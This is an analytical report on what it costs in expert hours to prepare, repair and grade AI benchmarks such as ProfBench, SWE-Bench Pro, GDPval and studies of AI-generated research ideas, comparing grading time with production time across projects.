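AI audits flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, or about two hours per flagged task (calculated). Dan and colleagues also describe the 404 hours as covering the whole repair, which changed or removed 480 tasks. That would average about 50 minutes for each of those tasks.

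The most common fault in the task descriptions was leaving out a requirement that the tests checked. In one task, two agents reported the name "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test accepted only "Sample". Other tests were too weak. One checked only how a new cache (a store of recently used data) handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

The engineers rejected the AI audits' flags on 45 tasks, so the audits could not have replaced the engineers. For each revised instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution wrote the code from the new text alone. Dan and colleagues kept the revision only if this code passed the hidden tests. This check is very good but takes a lot of expert work, because an engineer has to complete the task to check its revised instruction.

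### ProfBench: ten to twenty hours per task

A consulting report cannot be tested by running it like code, so Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, asked experts to break a good report down into statements that a grader can check one at a time. The benchmark has 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. One finance task is to write an investment memo on how a vaccination charity's funding arm raises money on capital markets.

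One expert carries each task through three stages:

1. The expert writes a request of the kind they might give a junior colleague.
2. The expert writes the criteria, with a reason and a level of importance for each.
3. The expert marks answers from three AI models as meeting or failing each criterion.

A reviewer from the same field must approve each stage before the next begins, often after several rounds of changes. Reviewers marked 41.4 percent of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. Wang and colleagues did not allow the experts to use language models at any stage.

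The 10 to 20 hours per task cover inventing the task, writing the criteria and marking sample answers. For the whole benchmark, that comes to 800 to 1,600 hours (calculated), shared among 38 experts. Wang and colleagues don't report the reviewers' time separately, so the full total is probably higher. They don't publish pay rates either, but say that hourly pay often exceeded what full-time employees in these professions earn. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, one task would cost $1,000 to $2,000.

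Each task has about 31 criteria on average. Some are very precise, such as one that requires a chemistry answer to give the pH of a mixture as 9.05, within 0.05. Others require the answer to make a particular point, such as that breaking a funding arm's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating.

Experts agree closely on criteria this narrow. Two more experts from the same field re-marked 1,127 ProfBench verdicts, and agreement reached a kappa of 0.912 (1 would be perfect). The sample answers met about half of all criteria, so that kappa corresponds to roughly 96 percent raw agreement (calculated). This is much better evidence of agreement than the Remote Labor Index's 94.4 percent, because a ProfBench grader who always gave the same verdict would be right only about half the time.

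### How well the AI grader applies the criteria

ProfBench's AI grader receives an answer and one criterion, without the original request, and replies yes or no. Wang and colleagues tested dozens of models and settings and chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the grader. It reasons at length about physics, chemistry and style, and briefly about everything else.

ProfBench scores a grader by averaging two F1 scores, one for the criteria an answer meets and one for those it fails, and subtracting a penalty if the grader is more generous to some models than to others. The chosen grader scored 78.7, or 78.2 after a penalty of 0.5. Guessing would score about 50. The grader still gets roughly one verdict in five wrong (calculated). It did best in physics, at 89.5 before the penalty, and worst in chemistry, at 68.9.

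Some of the grader's mistakes come from reading too narrowly. One criterion required a reaction in diethyl ether. The answer named diethyl ether near the beginning as the main solvent for all steps and described the reaction later, but the grader marked the criterion as unmet because the two facts were in different places.

The total scores are much closer to the experts' than the single verdicts are:

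| Model that wrote the answers | Score from experts | Score from the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.7 | 53.5 |
| Grok 4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.1 | 46.8 |

Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in the total score, so the AI grader can be used to compare models, but not to show a chemist which step of a plan is wrong. Small differences between models are also unreliable. o3 scored 0.9 points higher than Grok 4 when experts graded, but the gap was 3.0 points with the AI grader.

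The match may also be slightly overstated, because Wang and colleagues chose where the grader should reason at length after seeing how it did on these same answers. They could have tested that choice on the half of the benchmark they keep private.

Grading is cheap. Each model writes 16 answers to each of the 40 public tasks, and judging all 640 answers costs about $3.50, or about half a cent each (calculated). Having o3 write them costs about $48. The $12 run that Wang and colleagues also advertise is the cost of having o3 write an average of four answers per task, not of grading them.

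In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), experts revised detailed rubrics for 100 office tasks that took people an average of 2.32 hours each. The researchers translated the rubrics into programs that score the finished files, so the scores don't depend on which AI grader is available. They also investigated cases where a program and a human disagreed.

Choosing the tasks was a large part of the work, and a figure for "hours per rubric" would not include it. Practitioners proposed 1,715 tasks, and experts cut these to 595. Three senior experts then judged each of the 595, a calculated total of 1,785 judgments, before the final selection of 100.

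### UpBench: written criteria, but people still grade

People, rather than AI, can grade work against expert-written criteria. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took 322 small jobs from the freelance platform Upwork and had experienced freelancers write 5 to 20 criteria for each. Freelancers also graded every AI submission against these criteria and explained their verdicts.

Yi and colleagues don't report how long the writing or grading took, or what they paid for it. The 96,000 hours mentioned in the paper are the hours the freelancers had worked on Upwork over their careers. The paper gives no measured grading time, only an instruction that each criterion should take less than one to two minutes to check. At that rate, a job with 20 criteria would take up to 40 minutes to grade.

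Three agents each attempted all 322 jobs, for a total of 966 first attempts. The published rates imply about 620 second attempts after human feedback (calculated). At a hypothetical 20 minutes each, grading all of these attempts would have taken about 530 hours.

This effort gave Yi and colleagues written feedback that an agent could use. Between 18 and 23 percent of the retried jobs passed on the second attempt. Some might have passed without the feedback, but Yi and colleagues did not test retries without it.

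Yi and colleagues told the rubric writers to avoid words such as "professional" and "high-quality", and they acknowledge that the criteria, though quick to check, miss taste and polish, which influence whether a client accepts the work. The Remote Labor Index abandoned rubrics for much the same reason. UpBench also did not measure how often two graders agree, so it is unclear how much the criteria improved consistency.

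### When preparation pays for itself

To find the break-even point, let P be the preparation hours for a task, h the expert hours needed to grade one attempt without that preparation, and r the expert hours that each attempt still needs afterwards. For n attempts, grading takes n × h hours without the preparation and P + n × r hours with it. Preparation therefore saves time when:

**n > P ÷ (h − r)**

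The number of attempts must exceed the preparation hours divided by the hours saved per attempt. If several experts would have graded each attempt, h is their combined time.

For ProfBench, P is 10 to 20 hours. This somewhat overstates the time spent preparing to grade, because it includes inventing the task, which any grading method requires. The AI grader needs no expert for a new answer, so r is zero. Wang and colleagues don't report how long an expert would need to judge an answer without the criteria, so the table uses times from the Remote Labor Index (RLI) and GDPval. It gives the first attempt by which the preparation has saved at least as much expert time as it took (calculated).

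| Expert time saved per attempt | 10 hours of preparation | 20 hours of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 34 minutes (three RLI judgments) | 18 | 36 |
| 109 minutes (one GDPval judgment) | 6 | 12 |
| 327 minutes (three GDPval judgments) | 2 | 4 |

In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues tested 28 models and settings with 16 answers each, or 448 attempts per public task, far more than any figure in the table. Even at 34 minutes per attempt, experts would have spent about 255 hours grading each task, compared with at most 20 hours preparing it.

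The true saving is smaller than 255 hours, because a project paying human graders would have collected fewer answers. Wang and colleagues found that an average of four answers per task is enough if tasks with more variable scores get more of them. That still makes 112 attempts per task, well past the break-even point.

UpBench is at the other extreme, with people grading every submission, so r may be as large as h. In that case, the rubric never saves as much time as it took to write, and it is worth writing only if it leads to better feedback or more consistent grades.

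Repairs add only a little to P. The 404 hours spent on SWE-Bench Pro come to 38 minutes for each of the 642 tasks that remained (calculated). Two more attempts per task would offset that, even if each saved only 34 minutes of expert time.

A bigger threat is that a task may be retired before it saves as much time as it took to prepare. A task that takes 20 hours to prepare and saves 109 minutes per attempt has saved only about 18 hours after ten attempts. Claude Opus 5 already solves 99.4 percent of the tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, so they no longer show much difference among the best models. REAP replaces its tasks so often that its developers consider it infeasible for people to check every new set. They use software to discard unsuitable requests, drop tests unrelated to the code change, and run the remaining tests several times to find any that give inconsistent results.

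The alternative is to reduce the effort of preparation. For *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs, an AI agent drafts test suites of hundreds or thousands of lines, then an engineer looks for gaps and makes the design decisions. This lowers P, but it relies on the engineer noticing what the AI left out.

Any saving depends on the automatic grades being right, which experts can check with little extra work by regrading a sample by hand. If they regrade one attempt in ten, r becomes a tenth of h, and the break-even point rises by only 11 percent. In the table's middle row, with 20 hours of preparation, it moves from the 12th attempt to the 13th.

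## Research ideas and proposals: what expert reading costs

The value of a new research idea depends on experiments that nobody has run, so experts can't list in advance what a good proposal must contain. ProfBench's experts could do this for a chemistry answer, which had to give a pH of 9.05. Reviewers of a proposal instead compare it with work they know and estimate its chances of success. One reading takes about half an hour, far less than the tens of hours needed to grade a PaperBench replication, but reviewers agree with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance.

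### Half an hour per idea

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. Each idea proposed a new way of prompting language models and included a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote competing ideas on the same topics.

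A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the AI's prose. In a small check, experts guessed the source correctly half the time.

Writers took 5.5 hours on average, and reviewers took 31.7 minutes per idea, ranging from 5 minutes to two hours. Reviewers gave five scores from 1 to 10 and a written reason for each. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to argue that the idea wasn't new, so they probably spent some of the time searching the literature.

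One review therefore took 9.6 percent as long as writing the idea (calculated). The ratio is probably lower for a serious research proposal. Twelve of the 49 writers had their idea before the study began, and the 5.5 hours don't include their earlier thinking. The writers also ranked their idea, on average, only in the top 43 percent of those they had worked on, and a researcher's best idea may well take longer.

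Si and colleagues paid $25 per review, which works out to about $47 an hour. Writers received $300 per idea, with a $1,000 bonus for the top five, so a review cost about 8 percent as much as an idea before bonuses.

The reviewers covered three sets of 49 ideas: the human ones, the agent's own top choices, and a set that the lead researcher picked by hand from the agent's output. Seventeen ideas were in both AI sets, so there were 130 different ideas, with an average of 2.3 reviews each. By calculation, reviewing took 157 hours in all, or 73 minutes per idea, which is 22 percent of the writing time. This total excludes the lead researcher's reading for the hand-picked set. The agent generated 4,000 drafts per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, leaving some 1,400 ideas across the seven topics.

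### Too much disagreement to rank single ideas

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of all ideas, then checked whether the other half's scores put those ideas on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. By the same measure, conference reviewers, who had experimental results to look at, agreed 66.0 percent of the time in a consistency experiment at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9 percent of the time on 2024 submissions to ICLR, another large AI conference.

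The spread of the scores points the same way. Individual overall scores for human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.90 points. If all 49 ideas were equally good and the differences came only from the reviewers, averaging about 2.4 reviews per idea would shrink that to roughly 1.22. The actual figure was 1.16, so the averages say almost nothing about which human ideas were better. For the agent's top choices, the actual spread was 1.34 against an expected 1.14, which leaves some room for real differences. (The expected figures are calculated.)

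This noise matters less in comparisons between whole groups. Reviewers rated the agent's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, and the difference held up in three statistical tests. Two or three half-hour reviews per idea are enough to find out whether AI ideas look more novel on average, but choosing between two particular ideas would take many more.

### What changed when researchers carried out the ideas

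A high score on any of these measures doesn't guarantee that an idea will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by paying 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the earlier study. They randomly assigned each researcher a human or AI idea, without revealing its source, and gave them three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. Participants could change details such as the dataset but not the method itself.

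The work took an average of 112.6 hours per idea for the 19 human ideas and 93.7 for the 24 AI ideas, or about 102 hours overall (calculated). Researchers received $20 an hour, a $600 completion bonus and their computing costs. Another 23 people joined but didn't finish, and the averages exclude any time they spent.

A new group of 58 reviewers then judged the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. They wrote 181 reviews for $50 each and took 52.5 minutes on average.

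| | Research idea | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Production time | 5.5 hours | about 102 hours |
| One review | 31.7 minutes | 52.5 minutes |
| **Grading-to-production ratio, one review** | **9.6%** | **0.9%** |
| Average number of reviews | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Ratio, all reviews | 22% | 3.6% |
| Pay for one review ÷ pay for production | 8% | 1.9% |

*The ratios and the average numbers of reviews are calculated. Production pay excludes the bonuses for the best ideas and the computing costs.*

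A finished project took almost 19 times as long to produce as an idea, but only 1.7 times as long to review. The ratio of review to production is about twice as high in money as in time because reviewers earned about $57 an hour and the people doing the experiments earned about $26, including the bonus (calculated).

In 52.5 minutes, a reviewer can read a short paper, look through the code and fill in seven scores, but can't verify that the code does what the paper claims. The 0.9 percent covers only an opinion on the project, and checking the results would take far more effort.

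The new reviews gave a different picture of the AI ideas:

| Average score (1–10) | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI ideas had led on every measure but afterwards trailed on all of them. With only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. The evidence that AI ideas' scores fell more is much stronger, because Si and colleagues compared each idea with its own earlier score.

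Luck may explain some of the fall. On effectiveness, the AI ideas in the sequel started about half a point above the earlier study's average for AI ideas, and the human ideas started about a quarter of a point below the average for human ideas. If those gaps came from generous and harsh reviewers, the scores would have moved back toward the averages anyway. That could account for up to 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the human ones (calculated), leaving about one point that luck would not explain.

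The written comments help explain the rest. Early reviewers, who saw only the ideas, often assumed the method would work or admitted they couldn't tell. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Later reviewers could see the results, and one marked down an AI idea for empathetic chatbots because it barely improved on a simple prompt. Later reviewers also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs, which the early reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

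Feasibility scores correlated only weakly with overall scores in the early reviews (0.10). For six of the 24 AI ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed human-rater studies with automatic scoring to save time and money. Removing those six from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

The early review therefore took less time partly because reviewers had the easier task of judging how promising the idea looked. Early and late scores were only weakly correlated in most cases, so early scores are a poor substitute for testing which ideas work. The late verdict took 102 hours of research and 3.7 hours of reviewing per idea, almost 90 times the 73 minutes spent on the early one (calculated). Funding bodies must rely on early reviews because they decide before the work starts, but evaluators can have the ideas carried out first. They should do this for at least a sample of ideas if they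 want to claim that an AI system has good ones.

### TASTE: expert opinions as the answer key

In the idea studies, each new AI system would need new expert reviews. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) avoids this by testing AI systems on judging ideas instead of writing them. Experts gave their opinions on a fixed set of AI safety proposals, and models then predicted which of two proposals the experts preferred. The same opinions can be used to test any number of models.

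Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety system's designers hadn't thought to test. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher).

Four researchers judged each proposal. They first worked alone, with 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for 60 minutes and revised their scores. Each researcher therefore had six minutes to read and four minutes to discuss each proposal, which comes to 90 researcher-hours for the whole set (calculated). These are planned times, and Baig and colleagues don't report logged ones. The researchers received "professional rates", but the amount isn't given. There is no grading-to-production ratio because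 no person wrote the proposals.

Ten minutes is a third of what reviewers spent in the 2024 idea study, but these proposals were also much shorter, with a target of 200 to 250 words against about 900 for the average human idea. Agreement was poor at first, and Baig and colleagues measured how it changed as they became more selective. Each figure below compares a researcher's preference with those of researchers from the other discussion pair:

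| Preferences included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All, proposals for the same question | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence, same question | 59% | 68% |
| Strong confidence, scores at least 2 points apart, different questions | 59% | 79% |

Discussion didn't improve judgments on average. It helped only when a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question, or 18 percent (calculated). In the other comparisons, agreement was no better than chance.

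More reading time would remove only some of the disagreement. In the recorded discussions, 17 percent of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, 9 percent because someone didn't know of earlier work, and 6 percent because both readers found the text confusing. But 23 percent came from different expectations about how AI systems behave and 21 percent from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality, and careful readers can still differ on both however long they spend on a proposal.

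The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs, each with a clear preference from one strongly confident researcher. Expert time works out to about an hour per retained pair (calculated). Other researchers' scores supported 77 percent of these preferences. But two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preferences, and four supplied none (calculated).

### How the models did

Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the 19 models in the main comparison, matched the labels 60 percent of the time. The other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Divided among the 19 models, the 90 hours of expert work come to less than five hours per model (calculated).

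The gap between 60 and 77 percent is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The human figure could have been anywhere from 70 to 82 percent, depending on which surplus pairs Baig and colleagues dropped. It also comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models answered alone. Before discussion, researchers agreed on only 59 percent of similarly clear-cut pairs, so a single researcher with six minutes per proposal might not have done much better than Fable 5.

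Some of the models' errors arose because they often dwelt on how well a proposal answered its question, though the instructions told both people and models not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a question.

The weakest model's score of about 41 percent is consistent with guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 percent of runs (calculated). A score far below 40 percent would suggest that the model consistently prefers what these researchers dislike, but it wouldn't prove poor judgment, because so many of the labels come from two people.

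### Judging research with fewer expert readers

AI systems come closer to human reviewers on finished papers. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Pro rate 60 economics and social-science working papers that paid experts had already evaluated for The Unjournal, an open review platform. On overall quality, the model's ranking agreed with the experts' rankings about as well as those rankings agreed with one another. But the model bunched its ratings near the middle of the scale and missed some problems the experts had raised. The paper doesn't give the experts' hours or fees, but it mentions an AI reviewing tool that costs roughly $4 per paper, less than a tenth of the $50 reviewers received in the execution study.

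Waiting to see what researchers publish can also save reading time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. They scored more than 90,000 proposals this way. At 31.7 minutes each, one expert review per proposal would have taken over 47,000 hours (calculated). However, an excellent idea that nobody else had that year would score badly.

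*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) bases its scores on experimental results. An AI system designs a series of experiments on a given problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing the system needs to match an expert. The expert time goes into setting the baseline, which is the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks. Twenty-four people took part, with at least two attempting each task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the baseline, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

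That result is compatible with the low scores on TASTE. Sherburn tests whether a model can make progress on a problem that someone else has chosen, while Baig and colleagues test whether it can predict which proposals safety researchers consider worth pursuing. Experiments can answer the first question without an expert reader, but the second is about experts' preferences, so answering it still requires asking them.

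## Grading time compared with production time across the projects

Across the projects with figures for both grading and production time, a single grader's time ranges from 0.7 percent of production time in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to 27 percent in GDPval. One review of a research idea took about a tenth as long as writing the idea.

### The figures side by side

Each time in the table has a label. "Logged" times come from software or timesheets, "self-reported" times from the people who did the work, and "estimated" times from someone's judgment or assumption. "Reported" times are published averages that don't clearly fit any of those groups. All the ratios are calculated, and a dash means there is no figure.

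| Project | Production time | Grading time, one judgment | Graders | Preparation per task | Ratio, one grader | Ratio, all graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 h (self-reported) | 11.4 min (reported) | 2–3 | – | 0.7% | 1.3–2.0% |
| Finished research projects | 102 h (calculated from reported averages) | 52.5 min (reported) | 4.2 (calculated) | – | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| FrontierFinance, if 2.5 h covers all graders | 18.3 h (reported) | 1 h (calculated) | 2–3 | 5.5 h (calculated) | 6% | 14% |
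| Research ideas | 5.5 h (reported) | 31.7 min (reported) | 2.3 | – | 10% | 22% |
| FrontierFinance, if 2.5 h covers one grader | 18.3 h (reported) | 2.5 h (reported) | 2–3 | 5.5 h (calculated) | 14% | 33% |
| PaperBench | 48 h, work unfinished (logged) | 12 h (estimated) | 1 (estimated) | many tens of hours (reported) | 25% | 25% |
| GDPval | 6.7 h (self-reported, then reviewed) | 1.8 h (logged) | 3 | – | 27% | 81% |
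| APEX-Agents | 1.8 h (estimated); 1.4 h on 96 tasks (reported) | – | AI grader | – | – | – |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 2.3 h (reported) | – | software | – | – | – |
| ProfBench | – | – | AI grader | 10–20 h (reported) | – | – |

ProfBench's experts graded some work by hand, but Wang and colleagues include that time in the 10 to 20 hours. Each expert marked three sample answers, or about 92 verdicts per task (calculated). If each verdict took a minute, grading would account for about an hour and a half of the total.

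Three projects are missing from the table. UpBench published neither time, nobody wrote TASTE's proposals by hand, and SWE-Lancer's tests grade without people.

### Why the ratios differ so much

GDPval's ratio of grading time to production time is 41 times RLI's. A GDPval review takes 9.6 times as long as an RLI judgment, and an RLI project takes 4.3 times as long to produce as a GDPval deliverable. All three figures are calculated. A good part of the gap therefore comes from project length rather than from how graders work.

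Mazeika and colleagues attribute RLI's fast grading to the poor quality of the AI's work, but this explanation doesn't fit other projects well. PaperBench's best agent in the main experiment scored only 21 percent, yet Starace and colleagues found that experts needed tens of hours to grade an attempt. Bad work saves grading time only if the grader may stop at the first serious fault, and a PaperBench grader has to judge every criterion. In the finished research projects, people did the experiments and wrote the papers, and grading still took less than 1 percent as long as production.

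Early stopping and time limits can't explain much of the gap either. If every RLI grader had used the full 20 minutes, the ratio of grading time to production time would have been 1.2 percent. Reaching GDPval's 27 percent would take nearly eight hours per judgment (calculated).

The time limits may still have influenced how long grading took. RLI's graders used an average of 57 percent of the 20 minutes allowed for judging one AI deliverable and 58 percent of the 30 minutes allowed for comparing two (calculated). If graders paced themselves by the limit, a longer limit would have produced a longer average. But two figures are weak evidence of this, and the researchers had chosen both limits after trying out the task.

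The number of decisions predicts grading hours fairly well. One overall verdict took 11 minutes in RLI and 109 minutes in GDPval, about 38 decisions took one to two and a half hours in FrontierFinance, and PaperBench's 416 criteria take an assumed 12 hours or more. But the number of decisions is a poor predictor of the ratio of grading time to production time. GDPval's graders give a single ranking, yet its ratio is the highest in the table, slightly above PaperBench's.

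RLI's graders had the freelancer's version and knew it was the standard. GDPval's experts also saw a professional's version, but it was unlabeled, so they had to assess both deliverables from scratch. Splitting their 109 minutes evenly gives about 55 minutes per deliverable, or 13 percent of production time, close to the higher FrontierFinance figure. Grading one deliverable alone would take longer than 55 minutes, because the grader would still have to study the request and its files.

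A reference is also less useful if it has faults. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the economic value of AI work with the energy it uses, adds a rubric to its comparisons so graders can still refer to the task's requirements when the expert's version is flawed.

Familiarity with the task matters more for GDPval than for the other projects, because Patwardhan and colleagues averaged only first-time reviews. If the same three experts graded all three of a model's attempts at a task, and a repeat review took half as long as a first one, the average would fall from 109 to 73 minutes and the ratio from 27 to 18 percent. PaperBench's design has the opposite bias, since its ceiling of 15 minutes per criterion is meant for a grader who already knows the paper. Practice also shortens production time, as it did for FrontierFinance's lender models, which raises the ratio.

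None of these causes explains every row. The ratio probably depends on both how much the grader has to verify and how long the work took to make. RLI's graders and the reviewers of finished research didn't have to verify every part of the work, which had taken days or weeks to make, and both ratios are below 1 percent. FrontierFinance's graders had to trace formulas, and PaperBench's had to compare code with a paper. Reviewers of research ideas had no results to verify, but their ratio reached 10 percent because an idea took only 5.5 hours to write.

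Grading time also depends on the type of work. Brand and Burnham point out that RLI includes only projects whose output people can judge by looking or listening, and faults in such work are usually quicker to spot than a wrong year in a financial forecast.

### How the choice of production time changes the ratio

The ratios look more exact than they are. GDPval's grading time comes from software, but its production time could be any of three published figures:

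| Production time for GDPval's 220 tasks | Hours | One grader | Three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, from the table of task characteristics | 9.49 | 19% | 57% |
| Mean, from the analysis of savings | 6.73 | 27% | 81% |
| Median, from the table of task characteristics | 5.00 | 36% | 109% |

Three experts together spend longer grading a deliverable than the median time one professional spends making it. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets a mean review time, 109 minutes, against a median production time. If a few very long reviews raise that mean, a typical review takes less time and the 36 percent figure is too high.

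The choice between mean and median matters most when a few tasks are extremely long. The mean is 2.5 times the median in RLI and 1.9 times the median in GDPval's task table. In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, Zhou and colleagues recorded a mean of 2.32 hours, only 14 percent higher than the median of 2.03. Their longest task took about eight hours, compared with 100 hours in GDPval and 450 in RLI.

Replacing an estimated production time with a measured one can move the ratio in either direction. FrontierFinance's estimate was too low, so its ratio falls from 20 to 14 percent with the measured time. The estimates in APEX-Agents were too high. Vidgen and colleagues had experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks do 96 of the 480 from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an average estimate of 1.70 hours for the same tasks. APEX-Agents uses an AI grader, but if a person needed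 20 minutes to grade each task, the ratio would rise from 20 percent with the estimate to 24 percent with the measured time.

Vidgen and colleagues report an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33 percent, but they compared the actual average for 96 tasks, 1.37 hours, with the estimated average for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours. For the 96 tasks alone, the overestimate is 0.33 hours, or 24 percent (calculated). Krumdick and colleagues mix the same two sets of tasks when they list 1.8 estimated and 1.4 actual hours side by side for APEX-Agents. If the estimates for the other tasks were too high by the same proportion, the whole benchmark would average about 1.5 hours per task (calculated).

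Brand and Burnham's comparison of benchmarks gives average human times of 29 hours for RLI, 2 for APEX-Agents and 7 for GDPval. These figures mix freelancers' recollections, task writers' estimates and self-reports that other professionals corrected. The APEX-Agents figure would round down to 1 hour if it came from the measured tasks.

Production time can also include time spent checking the work. *Joules-to-GDP* divides its experts' recorded time into reading the request, using the source files, doing the task and checking the result, so the ratio of grading time to production time doesn't cleanly separate checking from making. If professionals spent a fifth of GDPval's 404 minutes checking their own work, for example, an outside review would take 34 percent as long as the remaining work, up from 27 percent of the full 404 minutes (calculated).

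AI assistance affects production time as well. Zhou and colleagues timed people working without language models, while PaperBench's participants could use ChatGPT and similar tools. *Joules-to-GDP* therefore keeps two references, one from an expert working alone and one from an expert using AI. The second includes time spent waiting for the AI and correcting its output, and on some tasks it took longer than working alone. Switching between the two kinds of reference could change a project's ratio even if its grading stayed the same.

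### Why the ratio of averages is not the average ratio

Every ratio in the main table divides one average by another:

**ratio of averages = total grading time ÷ total production time**

**average ratio = the mean of (grading time ÷ production time), taken task by task**

Long tasks dominate the ratio of averages because they contribute most of the production hours. In the average ratio, every task counts equally.

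FrontierFinance is the only project here with published production times for each task it graded by hand. The ten tasks took 6.5, 7.5, 11, 11, 17, 19, 20, 21, 35 and 35 hours. If each needed 2.5 hours of grading, average grading time would be 14 percent of average production time (2.5 ÷ 18.3), while the ten individual ratios would average 18 percent.

If grading time were instead exactly proportional to production time, every task would have a ratio of 14 percent and the two measures would agree. A longer model probably takes somewhat longer to grade, but not proportionally longer, in which case the average ratio would lie between 14 and 18 percent.

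The difference would be larger for GDPval, whose task lengths vary more. Patwardhan and colleagues don't publish times for individual tasks, but they give the quartiles (2.38, 5 and 10 hours) and the maximum (100 hours). If every review took 109 minutes, the ratio would be at least 76 percent in the shortest quarter of tasks, 36 percent in the next, 18 percent in the third and 2 percent in the longest quarter. The average ratio would be at least 33 percent, while the ratio of averages for the same production times is 19 percent. All these percentages are calculated.

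The ratio of averages is the right one for planning a budget, because multiplying it by the total production hours gives the total grading hours. The average of the per-task ratios is the ratio to expect for a single task picked at random.

### Longer tasks and longer grading

It is tempting to read the main table as evidence of how grading time grows with the length of a task. Sorting the rows by production time shows why that doesn't work:

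| Production time | Work | One judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 hours | Research idea | 32 minutes |
| 6.7 hours | GDPval deliverable | 109 minutes |
| 18.3 hours | Financial model | 1 to 2.5 hours |
| 28.9 hours | RLI project | 11 minutes |
| 48 hours | PaperBench attempt | 12 hours (estimated) |
| 102 hours | Finished research project | 53 minutes |

Grading time shows no visible pattern as task length changes, because the field, the method and the strictness of the grading also change from row to row. A line fitted through these points would mostly reflect differences in what graders had to do. For a 50-hour task, the lowest and highest single-grader ratios would give about 20 minutes and more than 13 hours per judgment (calculated).

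The two research rows are the closest to a fair comparison, because in both cases researchers in the same field filled in similar scores. Review time rose far less than production time between them, but one group read a proposal and the other read a paper with results and code, so the material differed in kind as well as length.

To answer the question, a project would have to grade tasks of very different lengths by one method and one standard, and publish the grading time for each. OpenAI probably has most of the data already, since its software logged reviews of 220 tasks ranging from half an hour to 100 hours. RLI covers an even wider range, but its 20-minute limit would hide much of any increase in grading time on the longest projects.

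## Why projects use AI graders, and how much expert time they save

Many projects use AI graders partly to save the cost of expert judgments, although a single judgment usually costs less than the work being judged. Projects also need a great many judgments, often quickly.

### Reasons other than price

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, has both problems. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an agent lists the changes to a processor design, diagnoses a fault, repairs it, gets the repair through a security review and writes to customers. The agent has to pass each assignment before it sees the next.

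In the first of two rounds, 17 systems made about 4,100 submissions, which required some 90,000 checklist verdicts (calculated). Each system worked through the tasks in one long sequence and waited for each submission to be graded. Claude Opus 5 worked for about 33 hours and made 349 submissions (calculated). If an expert had taken an hour to grade each submission, that run would have taken 349 hours longer.

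Waiting for expert grades also slows development. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used experts only in the final test, because of cost and speed, and relied on an AI grader to compare versions before then.

Outside users need a grader too, and their scores are comparable only if they all use the same one. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-R²*, had two AI graders score the same GDPval deliverables against rubrics, three times each:

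| Model that did the work | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Graded by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-R²-4B | 50.8–51.1% | 51.7–52.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.7–48.2% | 49.2–49.9% |

Agent-R²-4B led under both graders, usually by two to three points. If one team had graded it with Gemini and another had graded the runner-up with DeepSeek, the lead could have shrunk to about one point.

### Training needs a score for every attempt

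In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and a grader scores each attempt. Training uses those scores to make the higher-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model learns nothing from an attempt without a score.

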